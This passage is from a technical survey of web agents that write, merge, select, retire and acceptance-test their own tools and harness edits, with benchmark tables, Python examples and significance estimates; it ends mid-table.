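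If a script breaks during a user's task, a fresh agent takes over. That agent may finish the task, but the script stays broken. Prabhu and colleagues leave repairing scripts during use to future work.

With GPT-5 planning and GPT-5-mini operating the browser, WALT completed 52.9% of VisualWebArena tasks and 50.1% of WebArena tasks, the highest success rates among the systems compared in 2025. The conference version by Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) adds a test on 139 live websites, where WALT found 252 tools, fewer than two per site on average, and improved the success rate by 20.5% over an agent without tools.

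These scores also include a better page reader and a separate model that checks the result. On the classifieds site, Prabhu and colleagues tested the parts separately with GPT-5-mini:

| Tools | Page reader and checker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 57.5% |
| Discovered by WALT | No | 61.5% |
| Demonstrated by people | No | 66.0% |
| Discovered by WALT | Yes | 64.1% |

Prabhu and colleagues compare the last two rows and conclude that automatic discovery recovers most of the benefit of human demonstrations. But the system in the last row had two extra components, so it is fairer to compare 61.5% with 66.0%. By that measure, discovery recovered a little under half of the benefit.

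### Functions from runs that went well

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi et al., 2025) presents Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which learns while the agent works through users' tasks and skips exploration. When a model judges that a run succeeded, ASI removes the steps that caused errors and prompts a model to write functions from the rest. It then retries the task, starting with calls to the new functions.

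For this second attempt, ASI deletes any ordinary actions that followed the last function call. Otherwise a recorded final answer, such as "2", could pass the test even if the functions did nothing. ASI keeps a function only if the task succeeds again, the run calls the function, and every call to it changes the page. New functions passed only 15.6% of the time.

With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASI completed 40.4% of WebArena tasks. The same model completed 32.7% without ASI and 36.3% with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which stores procedures as text. Much of ASI's advantage over text seems to come from checking the functions. On the shopping site, the success rate was 32.6% with unchecked text, 39.0% with checked functions rewritten as text, and 40.1% with checked functions that the agent could call. The last two results differ by about two tasks.

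A function based on one run may also contain details that matter only to that run. *SCAFFOLD*, by He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), therefore requires at least two successful runs with similar requests. Whatever varies between the runs becomes a parameter, and the function must then work on another example. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, as the agent and GPT-4o as the toolmaker, SCAFFOLD completed 42.7% of WebArena tasks, compared with 29.1% for SkillWeaver. However, SCAFFOLD also retrains the agent's model. Without retraining, it completed 34.7%, which is 5.6 percentage points more than SkillWeaver.

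Other systems from 2026 are designed to make functions work on more sites. PolySkill, by Yu and colleagues, separates a function's goal from the code that achieves it on each site. *Beyond Domains* (2026) files functions by page layout, so that an agent can find a suitable one on an unfamiliar site. *DRIVE* (2026) stores each function with a description of the situations it suits.

### A retest with five models

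Zheng and colleagues found that tools helped a weaker model more, while Prabhu and colleagues found the opposite. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, reran both systems with their released tools and five base models. They also tested Hybrid-Agent, which uses programming interfaces written by people. These are the WebArena success rates without and with tools:

| Base model | WALT | SkillWeaver | Hybrid-Agent |
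|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 36.5% → 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 19.3% → 38.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 26.2% → 42.7% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 16.6% → 31.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 10.1% → 22.5% |

Lou and colleagues conclude that automatically written tools mainly pass ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. The results broadly fit this conclusion, though differences of a point or two could be chance. GPT-5-mini probably wrote WALT's tools, and the three models that did worse than GPT-5-mini without tools all improved with them. The procedures in SkillWeaver's tools came from GPT-4o's runs, and GPT-5-nano was the only model these tools helped on both WebArena and VisualWebArena. The human-written interfaces helped every model.

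GPT-5 without tools completed 52.8% of VisualWebArena tasks in WALT's harness, almost exactly WALT's published score with tools. The setups differed slightly, since Lou and colleagues used GPT-5 for both planning and browsing, but a high score for the whole system is still weak evidence that its tools help.

SkillWeaver's results are discouraging for an agent that writes tools for itself. When GPT-5 wrote the tools for the shop's administration site, GPT-5-mini improved from 25.3% to 31.3%, but GPT-5 itself improved only from 43.4% to 44.5%, a gain of about two tasks. Tools based on failures might do better because they start from something the model can't do. Recon-Act doesn't show whether they do, because its human Analyst can also pass on knowledge that the base model lacks.

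Newer models can still benefit from other models' successes. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compiled skills from verified runs, and these skills helped current models on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of workplace tasks outside the browser. In each of the nine combinations of model and setting, the model solved 73 to 94 tasks that it had failed without the skills, and failed 14 to 32 that it had solved without them. However, some of the skills came from the same tasks used in the test, which makes a gain easier to achieve.

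### Comparing the starting points

| | Exploration | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Functions the explorer finds | Tasks the agent can already do | Tasks the agent fails |
| Risk of unused tools | High if the explorer writes many | Lower, since each has had a use | Lower, since each answers a known need |
| Successful example needed | Of the new function | Of a user's task | In Recon-Act, of the failed task |
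| Main cost | Exploring each site in advance | Writing and checking during use | Diagnosing each failure |
| Gaps that no site function fills | Sometimes | Only if the agent found a way around them | Yes, if the diagnosis is right |

Exploration can cover far more of a site. WALT's tools include ones for creating, editing and deleting listings, while none of Recon-Act's eleven tools fills in a form. But an explorer can still miss something users need, and a failed run can directly reveal the missing tool. One WALT run failed on a request to find a certain boat, give it five stars and leave a comment, partly because the agent had no reliable way to give a rating.

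Aiming for broad coverage produces tools that go unused. SkillWeaver wrote an average of 88 tools per WebArena site, and Lou and colleagues found that the agent never called a large share of them. Many were long procedures for one narrow purpose. WALT averaged eight tools per site, but the agent attempted 45% of the tasks without using any.

Learning from successful runs is more limited, because if an agent never completes a certain kind of task, ASI has no run to turn into a function. SkillWeaver and WALT avoid this by having the agent practise smaller parts of a task, so it only has to succeed at a search or a sort. Recon-Act needs a successful run of the whole task, which its agent can't yet produce.

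The effort these methods require is hard to compare because it comes at different times. SkillWeaver explores WebArena's five sites for 800 iterations in total, but many users can then use the resulting tools. Recon-Act needs only a few tasks per site, but a person has to diagnose each failure. ASI does its extra work while solving tasks, partly because, as *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) points out, checking a function means attempting the task again.

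In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could use that computation better. They gave a plain agent 15 steps per task and gave agents with ASI or written memories 10 steps. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent completed 44.8% of the tasks using about 74,000 tokens per task, while ASI completed 41.0% using about 107,000. The plain agent also had the highest average with the two other models they tried. Many of ASI's functions were also fragile because they referred to page elements by numbers that can change when the page reloads. Hajimiri and colleagues don't extend this result to SkillWeaver or WALT, which create their tools in advance.

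An agent can find a function by exploring a site without learning why it matters, as Recon-Act's grid view illustrates. Lou and colleagues reproduce one of WALT's sorting tools, which can also set the view mode, according to its description. An explorer can therefore find such a switch, but the agent doesn't learn from exploration to use it when the pictures are too small to recognise.

A site may also lack a function the agent needs, such as one that describes a picture in words. SkillWeaver can write some of these missing functions, such as ones that gather data from many parts of a page. WALT mostly looks for existing controls. Its page reader, which combines text and pictures for the model, came from Prabhu and colleagues rather than from exploration. Analysing failures is the most direct way to find out which functions are missing.

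### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of failure analysis when the result is code for a web agent. WALT scores well above Recon-Act's 36.48% on VisualWebArena, but their base models and harnesses differ too much for the scores to show that effect. A fair test would keep the agent, the toolmaker and the computing budget the same, and change only whether the toolmaker is given failed runs.

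The closest experiment, in *ReasoningBank* (2025), tests written advice rather than tools. The agent keeps a memory of lessons from past runs. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, it completed 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well, a difference of about six tasks. Adding failures to AWM, a method designed to learn only from successes, lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. Failed runs may therefore lower performance if a system treats them as examples to follow.

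Outside the browser, *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) tested skills written automatically from different mixes of successful and failed runs. Skills from failures alone consistently did worst. The best mix was mostly successes for fixing software, but mostly failures for simulated household tasks, where failed runs showed which actions were invalid. *MAGE* (2026) ran the reverse of the ReasoningBank test, adding a model's own successes to written corrections of its failures. This raised the average score on five reasoning benchmarks by 7.0 points.

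## Adding, merging and choosing among tools

The agent can't use a finished function until it is registered with the harness. In Recon-Act, the Tool Manager (for now a person) registers it. Each registered tool has a name, a description and a mode, either Hint or Decision. The Master chooses tools by name and description, so a careless name or description can do as much harm as a bug.

### A new tool or another branch?

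In the lamp shop, `cheapest_first` works until a user asks for the most expensive lamp. A second tool, `dearest_first`, would be an almost exact copy. The Master would then have two similar descriptions to tell apart, and a programmer would have to repair both functions whenever the shop changed its addresses. Adding a branch to the existing tool avoids this:

```python
DIRECTIONS = {"cheapest": "asc", "dearest": "desc"}

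def sort_by_price(url="", order="cheapest", **others):
    """Sort the current product list by price, cheapest or dearest first."""
    if order not in DIRECTIONS:
        return ""                          # unknown order
    direction = DIRECTIONS[order]
    parts = urlsplit(url)
    if not parts.path.startswith("/category/"):
        return ""                          # not a product list
    query = dict(parse_qsl(parts.query))
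    if query.get("sort") == "price" and query.get("dir") == direction:
        return ""                          # already sorted
    query.update(sort="price", dir=direction)
    query.pop("page", None)                # go back to page 1
    new_url = urlunsplit(parts._replace(query=urlencode(query)))
    return f"goto [{new_url}]"

cheapest_first = sort_by_price             # the old name still works
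```

A call that omits `order` still returns the cheapest lamps first. If the Master passes an unexpected value such as "priciest", the tool returns an empty string, which is better than sorting the list in the wrong order. The last line keeps the old name working in code, but only `sort_by_price` needs a description in the Master's list.

He and colleagues require this kind of conditional logic in every update so that earlier calls still work as before. The logic is easy to get slightly wrong because every Recon-Act tool receives the same bundle of arguments. If that bundle already contained an order number under the name `order`, the old function would have ignored it, but the new one would read it and do nothing.

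### Why merging was the hardest part

He et al. call merging code the "toughest work" of the Tool Manager's job. The Coder writes each tool for the current request, so without merging, every variation on a request adds another tool.

The names are also unreliable, because the agents never see the whole page context and can misjudge what a tool covers. A tool called "price sorter" might sort only from low to high, and one called "voter" might only downvote. A Master that relies on the name "voter" will then downvote a post the user wanted to upvote. People therefore rename the tools, adjust their branches and merge them where it makes sense. Each merge is harder than the last, because the new branch has to work without changing any of the older ones.

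Recon-Act's final list still includes both UpVoter and DownVoter, whose descriptions differ by one word. A single tool with a direction argument could replace them. The list also has two price sorters, but these serve different sites, and He and colleagues tie tools to sites to prevent mix-ups.

Some newer systems merge tools automatically. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), on agents for quantum chemistry, describes a merging agent that groups tools with similar descriptions and call formats, backs them up, and drafts a combined version. It deletes the originals only after another agent verifies the replacement. In one case it merged separate tools for molecules in gas and in solution by making the solvent an optional parameter, much like `order` above. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) uses a more thorough check, testing a merged tool on every example that used any of the originals.

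Repeated edits can also make a library worse. *SKILL-KD* (2026) traces the changes to a written rule for extracting numbers from documents. Successive edits added instructions to keep units, then to drop units already stated in the question, then to treat currency differently. In a spreadsheet library, the rules grew to 2,930 words, and some applied only to particular cells. Each edit recorded a real failure, but together they made the right rule harder to find.

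### Who picks the tool, and what happens when it fails

He and colleagues say they hard-coded the router, which dispatches the Master's calls, to keep tools effective and help the system generalise, but they don't list its rules. An obvious rule would be to check the current site, since several tools, according to their descriptions, "can only be called" on a particular site.

A check on the type of page would help less, because six of the seven forum tools have the same condition in their descriptions, that the agent is on a post's detail or comment page. The Master must use the user's request to choose among them, and He et al. acknowledge that it sometimes calls tools incorrectly. They suggest merging tools to give the Master fewer choices, which would be easier than finding a better one.

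The Execution Agent takes over when a call fails, but it can't catch a wrong choice of tool that runs without error. If the Master calls UpVoter instead of DownVoter, the tool returns a valid click, the system executes it, and the Execution Agent doesn't take over.

### How a larger toolset affects the choice

Eleven tools are not many, but libraries that grow automatically can reach hundreds or thousands of entries. Most research on large libraries concerns skills, meaning instruction files, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent opens when it needs them. As with tools, the agent has to choose among skills from short descriptions.

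In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three open models 82 tasks along with the relevant skills, then added irrelevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of relevant skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. The share of runs in which they opened no skills rose from 9.3% to 51.6%, but they rarely opened the wrong one.

The models could still find 73.9% of the right skills when their only job was to choose from the same long list. They had trouble when they had to choose while also reading files, planning and working on the task. In a smaller test on ten tasks, hiding the descriptions of the irrelevant skills raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18.3% to 63.3%, although the list stayed about as long. The meaning of the extra descriptions therefore seems to matter more than their length.

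Success rates can hide this. On a smaller set of tasks, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. The model mostly managed without the relevant skills, so its success rate alone doesn't show whether the library was working.

Agents choose the wrong skill more often when skills overlap. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) expanded small sets of helpful skills to libraries of 202, and the success rate fell by 21 percentage points. They attribute 14 points to worse selection and 7 to the longer prompt, though the second estimate is indistinguishable from zero. In a task to count coins in a Mario video, a skill for extracting video frames looked like a closer match to the request than the useful skill, and the agent opened it in all 26 runs. *What Does a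 Skill Actually Do?* (2026) points out that Song and Wei included only cases where the original skills had helped, so the 21-point drop is not typical of large libraries.

Broad descriptions are another danger. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, tested 15 models on 1,141 real skills and found that accuracy at choosing a skill falls with the logarithm of the library's size:

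$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx a - b \log N$$

Under this formula, accuracy falls as much when a library grows from 10 skills to 20 as when it grows from 100 to 200. In large libraries, very general entries ("black-hole skills" in the study) attract requests that other skills should handle. A merged tool therefore needs a description that states its limits, such as "Sorts product lists in this shop by price" rather than "helps with shopping".

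Even one unneeded tool can stop a model from answering questions it could otherwise answer. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on 500 questions, with and without a related tool they didn't need. With the tool, the share of questions answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 99.4% without the tool and 23.4% with it. It called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials, so wrong calls can't explain most of the loss. Adding one sentence to explain the tool's scope recovered up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also made models use the tool less when they did need it.

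### Showing the agent fewer tools

Full tool definitions take up a lot of space in an agent's context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a request. Loading definitions on demand, as ReCreate does, avoids most of this overhead. Other systems search a library for relevant tools, and MCP-Zero, which Xu and colleagues describe in their survey, lets the agent request definitions as it needs them.

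Loading on demand is not enough by itself, since Liu and colleagues' agents already worked that way. Choosing a short list before the task begins did help. These are the results with 1,000 irrelevant skills:

| How the agent finds a skill | Solved at least once in three runs | Tokens per run | Median time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every description while working | 38.6% | 1,966,000 | No separate step |
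| A model first picks up to five | 51.6% | 547,000 | 19 seconds |
| A similarity search first picks five | 46.5% | 503,000 | Not reported |
| Search first, then a model picks up to five | 52.8% | 554,000 | 41 seconds |

The short list may leave out a skill that the agent turns out to need later, which is a real risk in long web tasks. Recon-Act reduces this risk by choosing tools again at every step. Its Master chooses the tools and leaves ordinary actions to the Execution Agent, a division similar to the one that worked better for Liu and colleagues.

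The easiest way to filter web tools is by the address of the current page. The agent doesn't need the forum's tools while it is in the shop, and in Recon-Act this filter would cut the list from eleven tools to three. Shah and Kathrotia's warning signs of an overloaded toolset include frequent errors in tool arguments and inconsistent tool choices.

### Tools that go out of date

A website can change without notice to the people who wrote tools for it. *SKILL.nb* (2026) shows three versions of GitLab, a code-hosting site. In version 15.7, users open a project's history through a link labelled "48 Commits". In version 16.11, they use a button labelled "History", and by version 18.9 that button has moved. A tool that looks for the old link will fail, even though the site still offers the same function.

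Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, measured the effect on 355 tasks in GitLab, the shop software Magento, and WordPress. Each system learned on the original site and then attempted the same tasks on a newer version or a different theme. In a harder test, pop-ups also blocked the page:

| System | Original site | Changed site | Changed site with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI | 53.7% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
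| AWM | 50.1% | 41.3% | 16.9% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 41.2% | 19.1% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 17.8% | 9.7% |

Broken tools probably explain only part of these drops. AWM stores procedures as text and has no code to break, yet it also did much worse. ASI made about ten tool calls per 100 tasks on the changed site, and 13.5% of them failed. That is one or two failed calls per 100 tasks, but its success rate dropped by almost 12 points. The new pages also seem to have been harder for the agents to use.

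SkillWeaver used its tools much more, at 1.45 calls per task, and only 2% of the calls failed. Its success rate still fell by half. Some of its tools may have failed silently, as the lamp shop's price sorter could. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) warns that a tool can go stale without leaving any error in the log.

Regular checks can catch problems that failure logs miss. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, which lists the assumptions behind each skill and tests them. For the lamp shop, two assumptions would be that category page URLs begin with `/category/` and that `sort=price&dir=asc` puts prices in ascending order. A program could test the second by loading one category and checking the order of the first few prices. When SkillGuard gave the repairing model the assumption that had failed, the share of skills repaired in one round rose from 10% to 78%.

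The agent can also work around a stale tool. Chen and colleagues added a step to ASI that proposes up to two actions, checks which ones the current page allows, and ranks them. With the same tools, the average success rate across original and changed sites rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. Recon-Act has a fallback for failed calls, but its toolset doesn't change after training, so the stale tool would remain on the Master's list.

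### Deciding when to remove a tool

A harness can use its logs to retire tools that fail or that nobody uses. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) gives a rule for this. In simplified form, the system removes tool $u$ if

$$(n_u \ge n_{\min} \ \text{ and } \ E_u > \rho) \quad \text{or} \quad A_u > T$$

where $n_u$ is the number of calls, $E_u$ the share that failed, and $A_u$ the time since the last call. The minimum $n_{\min}$ protects a new tool from one unlucky failure. The full rule is more lenient toward tools that have been in the library for a long time, and the system also repairs or discards anything that depended on a removed tool.

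A tool's lifetime failure rate rises slowly after a website change breaks the tool. If a tool worked 200 times and then broke completely, it would have to fail 86 times in a row before its lifetime failure rate passed 30%. Counting consecutive failures would reveal the break much sooner.

Removing unused entries can help even when none of them is faulty. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to manage written lessons in agents that repeatedly try to improve machine-learning code. Deleting any lesson that the agent had ignored for five rounds improved results by 4.1% on average. In one setting, this left 31 lessons, compared with 312 in the unmanaged library. Merging similar lessons improved results by 2.2% on average, but sometimes made it less clear when a lesson applied.

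Removing a tool after five unused rounds would be far too strict for a general web agent. Tam and colleagues' agents worked on one task at a time, so a lesson they ignored was probably irrelevant. A tool for filing an annual tax return might go unused for eleven months and still be worth keeping. Filtering tools by site could hide it in the meantime.

### Browser Use's shared skills

Browser Use, a company that runs web agents for customers, says it already manages a library like this. Its co-founder Zunic writes in an undated company post, *Web Agents That Actually Learn*, that a second agent reviews each completed task and looks for what would have let the first agent finish in one to three calls. The second agent records a skill with a URL pattern, a recipe and the number of steps saved, and the company shares the skill with all its users.

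For example, Duo, a login check that many universities use, shows a prompt about whether to trust the device. The first agent made eight extra calls to deal with it and found that the prompt's button had a stable identifier. The second agent saved a recipe for detecting the prompt, clicking that button and waiting for the next page. According to Zunic, 254 later agents didn't have to work this out again.

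Agents that use a skill vote it up or down and write a reason. The second agent edits the skill in response to complaints. The Duo recipe, for example, went through three versions as agents met unusual cases. The system merges near-duplicates and retires a skill when its score drops below −3. *Selm* (2026) describes a similar research system that can add, edit, upvote, downvote and delete skills.

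The written reasons are the best part of this design, because an editor can't tell from a downvote alone whether the site changed or the agent used the wrong recipe. They also matter because the score may react slowly to a site redesign. If the score is a simple sum, a skill with 200 upvotes would need 204 downvotes before the system retired it, so an editor would have to fix the skill before then. The votes also depend on agents noticing that a skill misled them.

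Sharing skills creates a privacy risk, since a skill learned in one customer's account could contain an email address or a login token. Browser Use has a separate model reject such skills before they enter the library. Zunic doesn't report how often that model misses one, how many skills the system has retired, or how success rates compare with and without the library.

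## Testing a tool before it is kept

In Recon-Act, the Action Team can call a new tool as soon as the Tool Manager registers it, and training on a task ends once the evaluator accepts one run. A single success is weak evidence that the tool works, because the agent may have been lucky or may never have called the tool. The agent may also now fail at tasks it used to complete. Acceptance tests check for these problems before a tool becomes a permanent part of the toolset.

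### Six checks, cheapest first

Browser runs are slow and cost money, so the checks that need the fewest should come first.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Syntax errors, missing imports, the wrong kind of output | Code that runs but does the wrong thing |
| The agent executes the new code | Tools the Master never calls, branches whose condition is never true | Code that makes no difference or does harm |
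| The predicted step changes | Successes that had nothing to do with the tool | New mistakes later in the run |
| The failed task passes repeatedly | Luck and many wrong diagnoses | Fixes that only work for that task |
| Earlier successes survive | Regressions on known tasks | Regressions on unfamiliar tasks |
| Validation tasks don't get worse | Harm to tasks the toolmaker never looked at | Harm to kinds of task the set lacks |

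The toolmaker never sees the validation tasks, but scores on them help decide which changes are kept. The final measurement needs a separate set of held-out tasks, which must play no part in that decision.

Checking that code runs takes milliseconds. For the lamp shop, a programmer could call `sort_by_price` on a list of saved addresses and compare the output with the right answers. An address with two colour filters would reveal the bug that drops the black lamps, and a call without `order` would show whether the tool still behaves as before. The system in *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which edits the harness of an agent that operates desktop programs, also starts with code checks. A program checks each edit's syntax, size and permissions, then its imports, interfaces and unit tests. Only edits that pass go on to full runs.

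Code that works on its own can still go unused, for example because a misleading description keeps the Master from picking it. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) attaches to every change a signal that records when the new code runs, and drops the change if the signal never appears in the test runs. This could also remove useful code for rare situations, such as a tool that handles an expired login. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest checking whether the code runs on the failures it was meant to fix, and triggering such faults on purpose.

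GUI-HARVEST adds a check on the agent's behaviour. Before any full run, the model that wrote the edit predicts how that behaviour will change, for example that the agent will deal with an open save dialog before it reports success. A separate copy of the same model then reads the new runs and marks the prediction as supported, contradicted or inconclusive for each task. A prediction passes if more tasks support it than contradict it. In the lamp shop, the model could predict that the agent will load the sorted list before it opens any lamp. If the agent finds the $9 lamp by reading all four pages instead, its success did not come from the sorter.

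The failed task then needs several new attempts. Suppose the agent completes it 20% of the time without help, and a good tool would raise that to 80%:

| Required passes | Useless tool gets through | Good tool gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 51% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |

If each version is tested with a single run, a toolmaker who tries five useless versions has a 67% chance of seeing at least one pass. Requiring three passes out of three fixes this but rejects half of the good tools. Two more attempts recover many of them.

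Repeated attempts also expose some wrong diagnoses. On one task in the simulated apps of AppWorld, HarnessBank's editing model attributed a failure to missing knowledge when the cause was a limit of the base model. The agent failed the task in all 24 attempts before the patch and all 24 after it, and the system rejected the patch.

### A rule for gains and losses

A tool that fixes some tasks may break others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, divide their tasks into a set whose failed runs the editing model can read and a set that it never sees. They accept a change if the number of successes falls on neither set and rises on at least one. With the cheaper checks in front, the whole test looks like this:

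```python
def keep(change):
    if not code_checks_pass(change):
        return False                  # crashes or returns the wrong type
    if not new_code_ran(change):
        return False                  # the agent never used it
    if not predicted_step_changed(change):
        return False                  # something else explains the success
    if passes(change, failed_task, attempts=5) < 4:
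        return False                  # luck or a wrong diagnosis
    known = gained(change, KNOWN) - lost(change, KNOWN)
    unseen = gained(change, VALIDATION) - lost(change, VALIDATION)
    return known >= 0 and unseen >= 0 and max(known, unseen) > 0
```

`KNOWN` holds the tasks whose runs the toolmaker can read, including the failed one. A task counts as solved if the agent passes at least two of three attempts. A task is gained if only the new version solves it, and lost if only the old version does. With 40 tasks in each set, the last three lines need 240 browser runs for every candidate, so the quicker checks are worth having.

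Here are invented results for three versions of the price sorter, all of which pass the earlier checks:

| Version | Known tasks | Validation tasks | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts only the lamp category | 1 gained, 0 lost | 0 gained, 0 lost | Yes |
| Sorts any category | 4 gained, 1 lost | 5 gained, 1 lost | Yes |
| Sorts any category; description tells the Master to call it on every product list | 5 gained, 2 lost | 2 gained, 6 lost | No |

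The last version fails because many users want the newest or most popular item, and the tool keeps reordering their lists. The toolmaker might not have noticed this problem from the known tasks alone, where the gains outnumber the losses.

The lamp-only sorter passes because the rule accepts a gain on either set. Requiring a gain on the validation tasks would stop it, but would also reject a good fix for a problem that none of those tasks contains.

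The general sorter passes despite losing two tasks because the rule compares totals. Self-Harness also compares totals, so a change that fixes six tasks and breaks five can pass. Each lost task should be retried a few times. If a task keeps failing, the tool has caused a regression, perhaps through the bug with two colour filters, and a programmer should repair the tool before keeping it.

Some of these gains and losses will be chance. HarnessBank therefore looks at each task's change in average score over three attempts, and divides the mean change by its standard error. The result, $z$, must reach 1.96. If each task has simply been gained, lost or left alone, and few have changed, this is roughly

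$$z \approx \frac{\text{gained} - \text{lost}}{\sqrt{\text{gained} + \text{lost}}}$$

On the validation tasks, the general sorter has $z \approx 4/\sqrt{6} \approx 1.6$, so it would fall short of the threshold. The threshold is more lenient than it looks when few tasks change. Four gains and no losses give $z \approx 2$, but if gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. The threshold can also reject useful tools, because a sorter can't help with most tasks. Testing the sorter on tasks that involve a product list, plus a smaller general set to check for harm, would give a clearer answer for the same number of runs.

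Changes that pass tests separately may still conflict. Suppose one tool switches a page to grid view but drops the sort order from the page's address when it reloads, and another sorts by price but drops the grid view in the same way. Each works alone, but together they would keep undoing each other. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for Self-Harness puts edits that pass in the same round into the next version together, without first testing the combination.

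### What Recon-Act's stopping rule leaves out

Recon-Act retries its training tasks after each change to the toolset, which can reveal that a later tool has broken a task that an earlier tool fixed. But He and colleagues train only on tasks that the original agent failed, so training accuracy can't reveal whether the tools make the agent fail tasks it could already do.

The Tool Manager's conditional logic offers only partial protection, because the Master may now choose the new tool where it used to choose the old one or none.

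Training accuracy is also a coarse measure, since with nine tasks one lucky run raises it by 11 percentage points. He and colleagues use it to decide when to stop training, not as an acceptance test for each update. Training ends after a series of updates without improvement, but the rule doesn't call for removing those updates from the toolset.

### Overfitting to a few failures

A tool can solve a task by hard-coding the answer. If the request mentions a red blanket, the code could load the right blanket's page and add it to the cart. That tool would pass every attempt at the task but be useless for anything else. A sorter that works only for lamps is a milder case. The fewer failed runs a toolmaker has to learn from, the harder it is to tell which details belong to the site and which to one request.

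The simplest defence is to read the change before running it. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate model reads edits and rejects those that copy failed questions and their answers into the harness. *RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement; Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reader to reject edits that contain task names, specific values or answers. It does this before scoring, so that a memorised answer never earns a high score that later edits might build on.

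RRSI also limits how many edits one candidate can combine, with a smaller limit in later rounds. It accepts a candidate harness $H'$ only if

$$\hat{S}(H') \ge S^* - \delta$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the measured score, $S^*$ the best score so far, and $\delta$ the variation that Xia and colleagues found when they evaluated the unchanged harness repeatedly. Tying the minimum to the best score prevents a series of small declines from adding up. Larger gains can justify more tokens, within a set limit.

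To measure overfitting, Xia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks while the same model edited the harness. They then tested the results on 40 new legal tasks and on three other workplace benchmarks:

| Harness | Legal tasks used for editing | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Edited with no restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
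| Edited without the acceptance rules | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
| Edited with all of RRSI's rules | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The unrestricted version improved most on the tasks used for editing and least on the other benchmarks. The new legal tasks would hardly have revealed this, since all three edited versions scored about the same on them. Validation tasks for web tools are likely to miss such differences too if they come from the same site and templates as the tasks the toolmaker worked on. Some should come from templates, and ideally sites, that the toolmaker hasn't worked on.

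Validation tasks also become less reliable with repeated use. The more candidates a system compares on them, the more likely it is that the winner merely suits those tasks. In GUI-HARVEST, the average gain across six base models was 9.9 percentage points on the tasks used for diagnosis, 8.2 on the validation tasks and 5.4 on the test tasks, which were not used to choose the edits.

Luo and colleagues saw a sharper drop when they ran an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, for comparison. It tried 15 versions once on each of 15 coding tasks and chose the best. That version solved 11 tasks at first but only 8 when they evaluated it again. Chance could easily produce this result. If 15 versions each have a true success rate of 50%, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will solve 11 or more tasks.

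### Results from systems that edit their own harness

Self-Harness uses one model both to attempt tasks and to improve the harness. It groups failures by the evaluator's reason for rejecting them and by the behaviour that led there, proposes several small edits, and tests each edit with two attempts per task. Zhang and colleagues tried three models on command-line work, software repair and AppWorld. Success rates on tasks whose runs the editing model never saw rose in all nine combinations of model and task set, with gains from 1.5 percentage points (one more success in 66 attempts) to 36.7.

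The largest gain was for the open model GLM-5 on AppWorld, from 41.1% to 77.8%. However, the gate had used these same tasks for validation, rejecting edits that lowered the score, so the experiment did not separately measure how the final harness does on new tasks.

HarnessBank keeps test tasks out of every decision. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, edits the harness of a smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, and stores the best edit for each kind of failure so that later versions of the harness can combine these edits. Success rates rose on all seven test sets, by 5.1 to 15.4 percentage points. The smallest gain was in software repair, where 26 tasks were too few to distinguish it from chance. The smaller model repeatedly used up its reasoning allowance without taking an action. Much of the improvement came from code that detected these empty turns and restarted the model.

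GUI-HARVEST divides 361 tasks from OSWorld into 80 for diagnosis, 80 for validation and 201 for the final test. Qwen3-VL-32B improved most, from 43.0% to 53.2% on the test tasks. Without the check on predicted behaviour, the search produced a harness that scored 49.4%. Yang and colleagues appear to have run only one search per variant, so part of that gap could be luck. The diagnosis mattered more than this check, since the test score reached only 44.5% when they removed the screenshots from the evidence. They also adapted Self-Harness to the same starting agent, and it gained 2.0 points, compared with 10.2 for GUI-HARVEST.

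| System | Tested on | Web work | Gain on tasks outside the gate |
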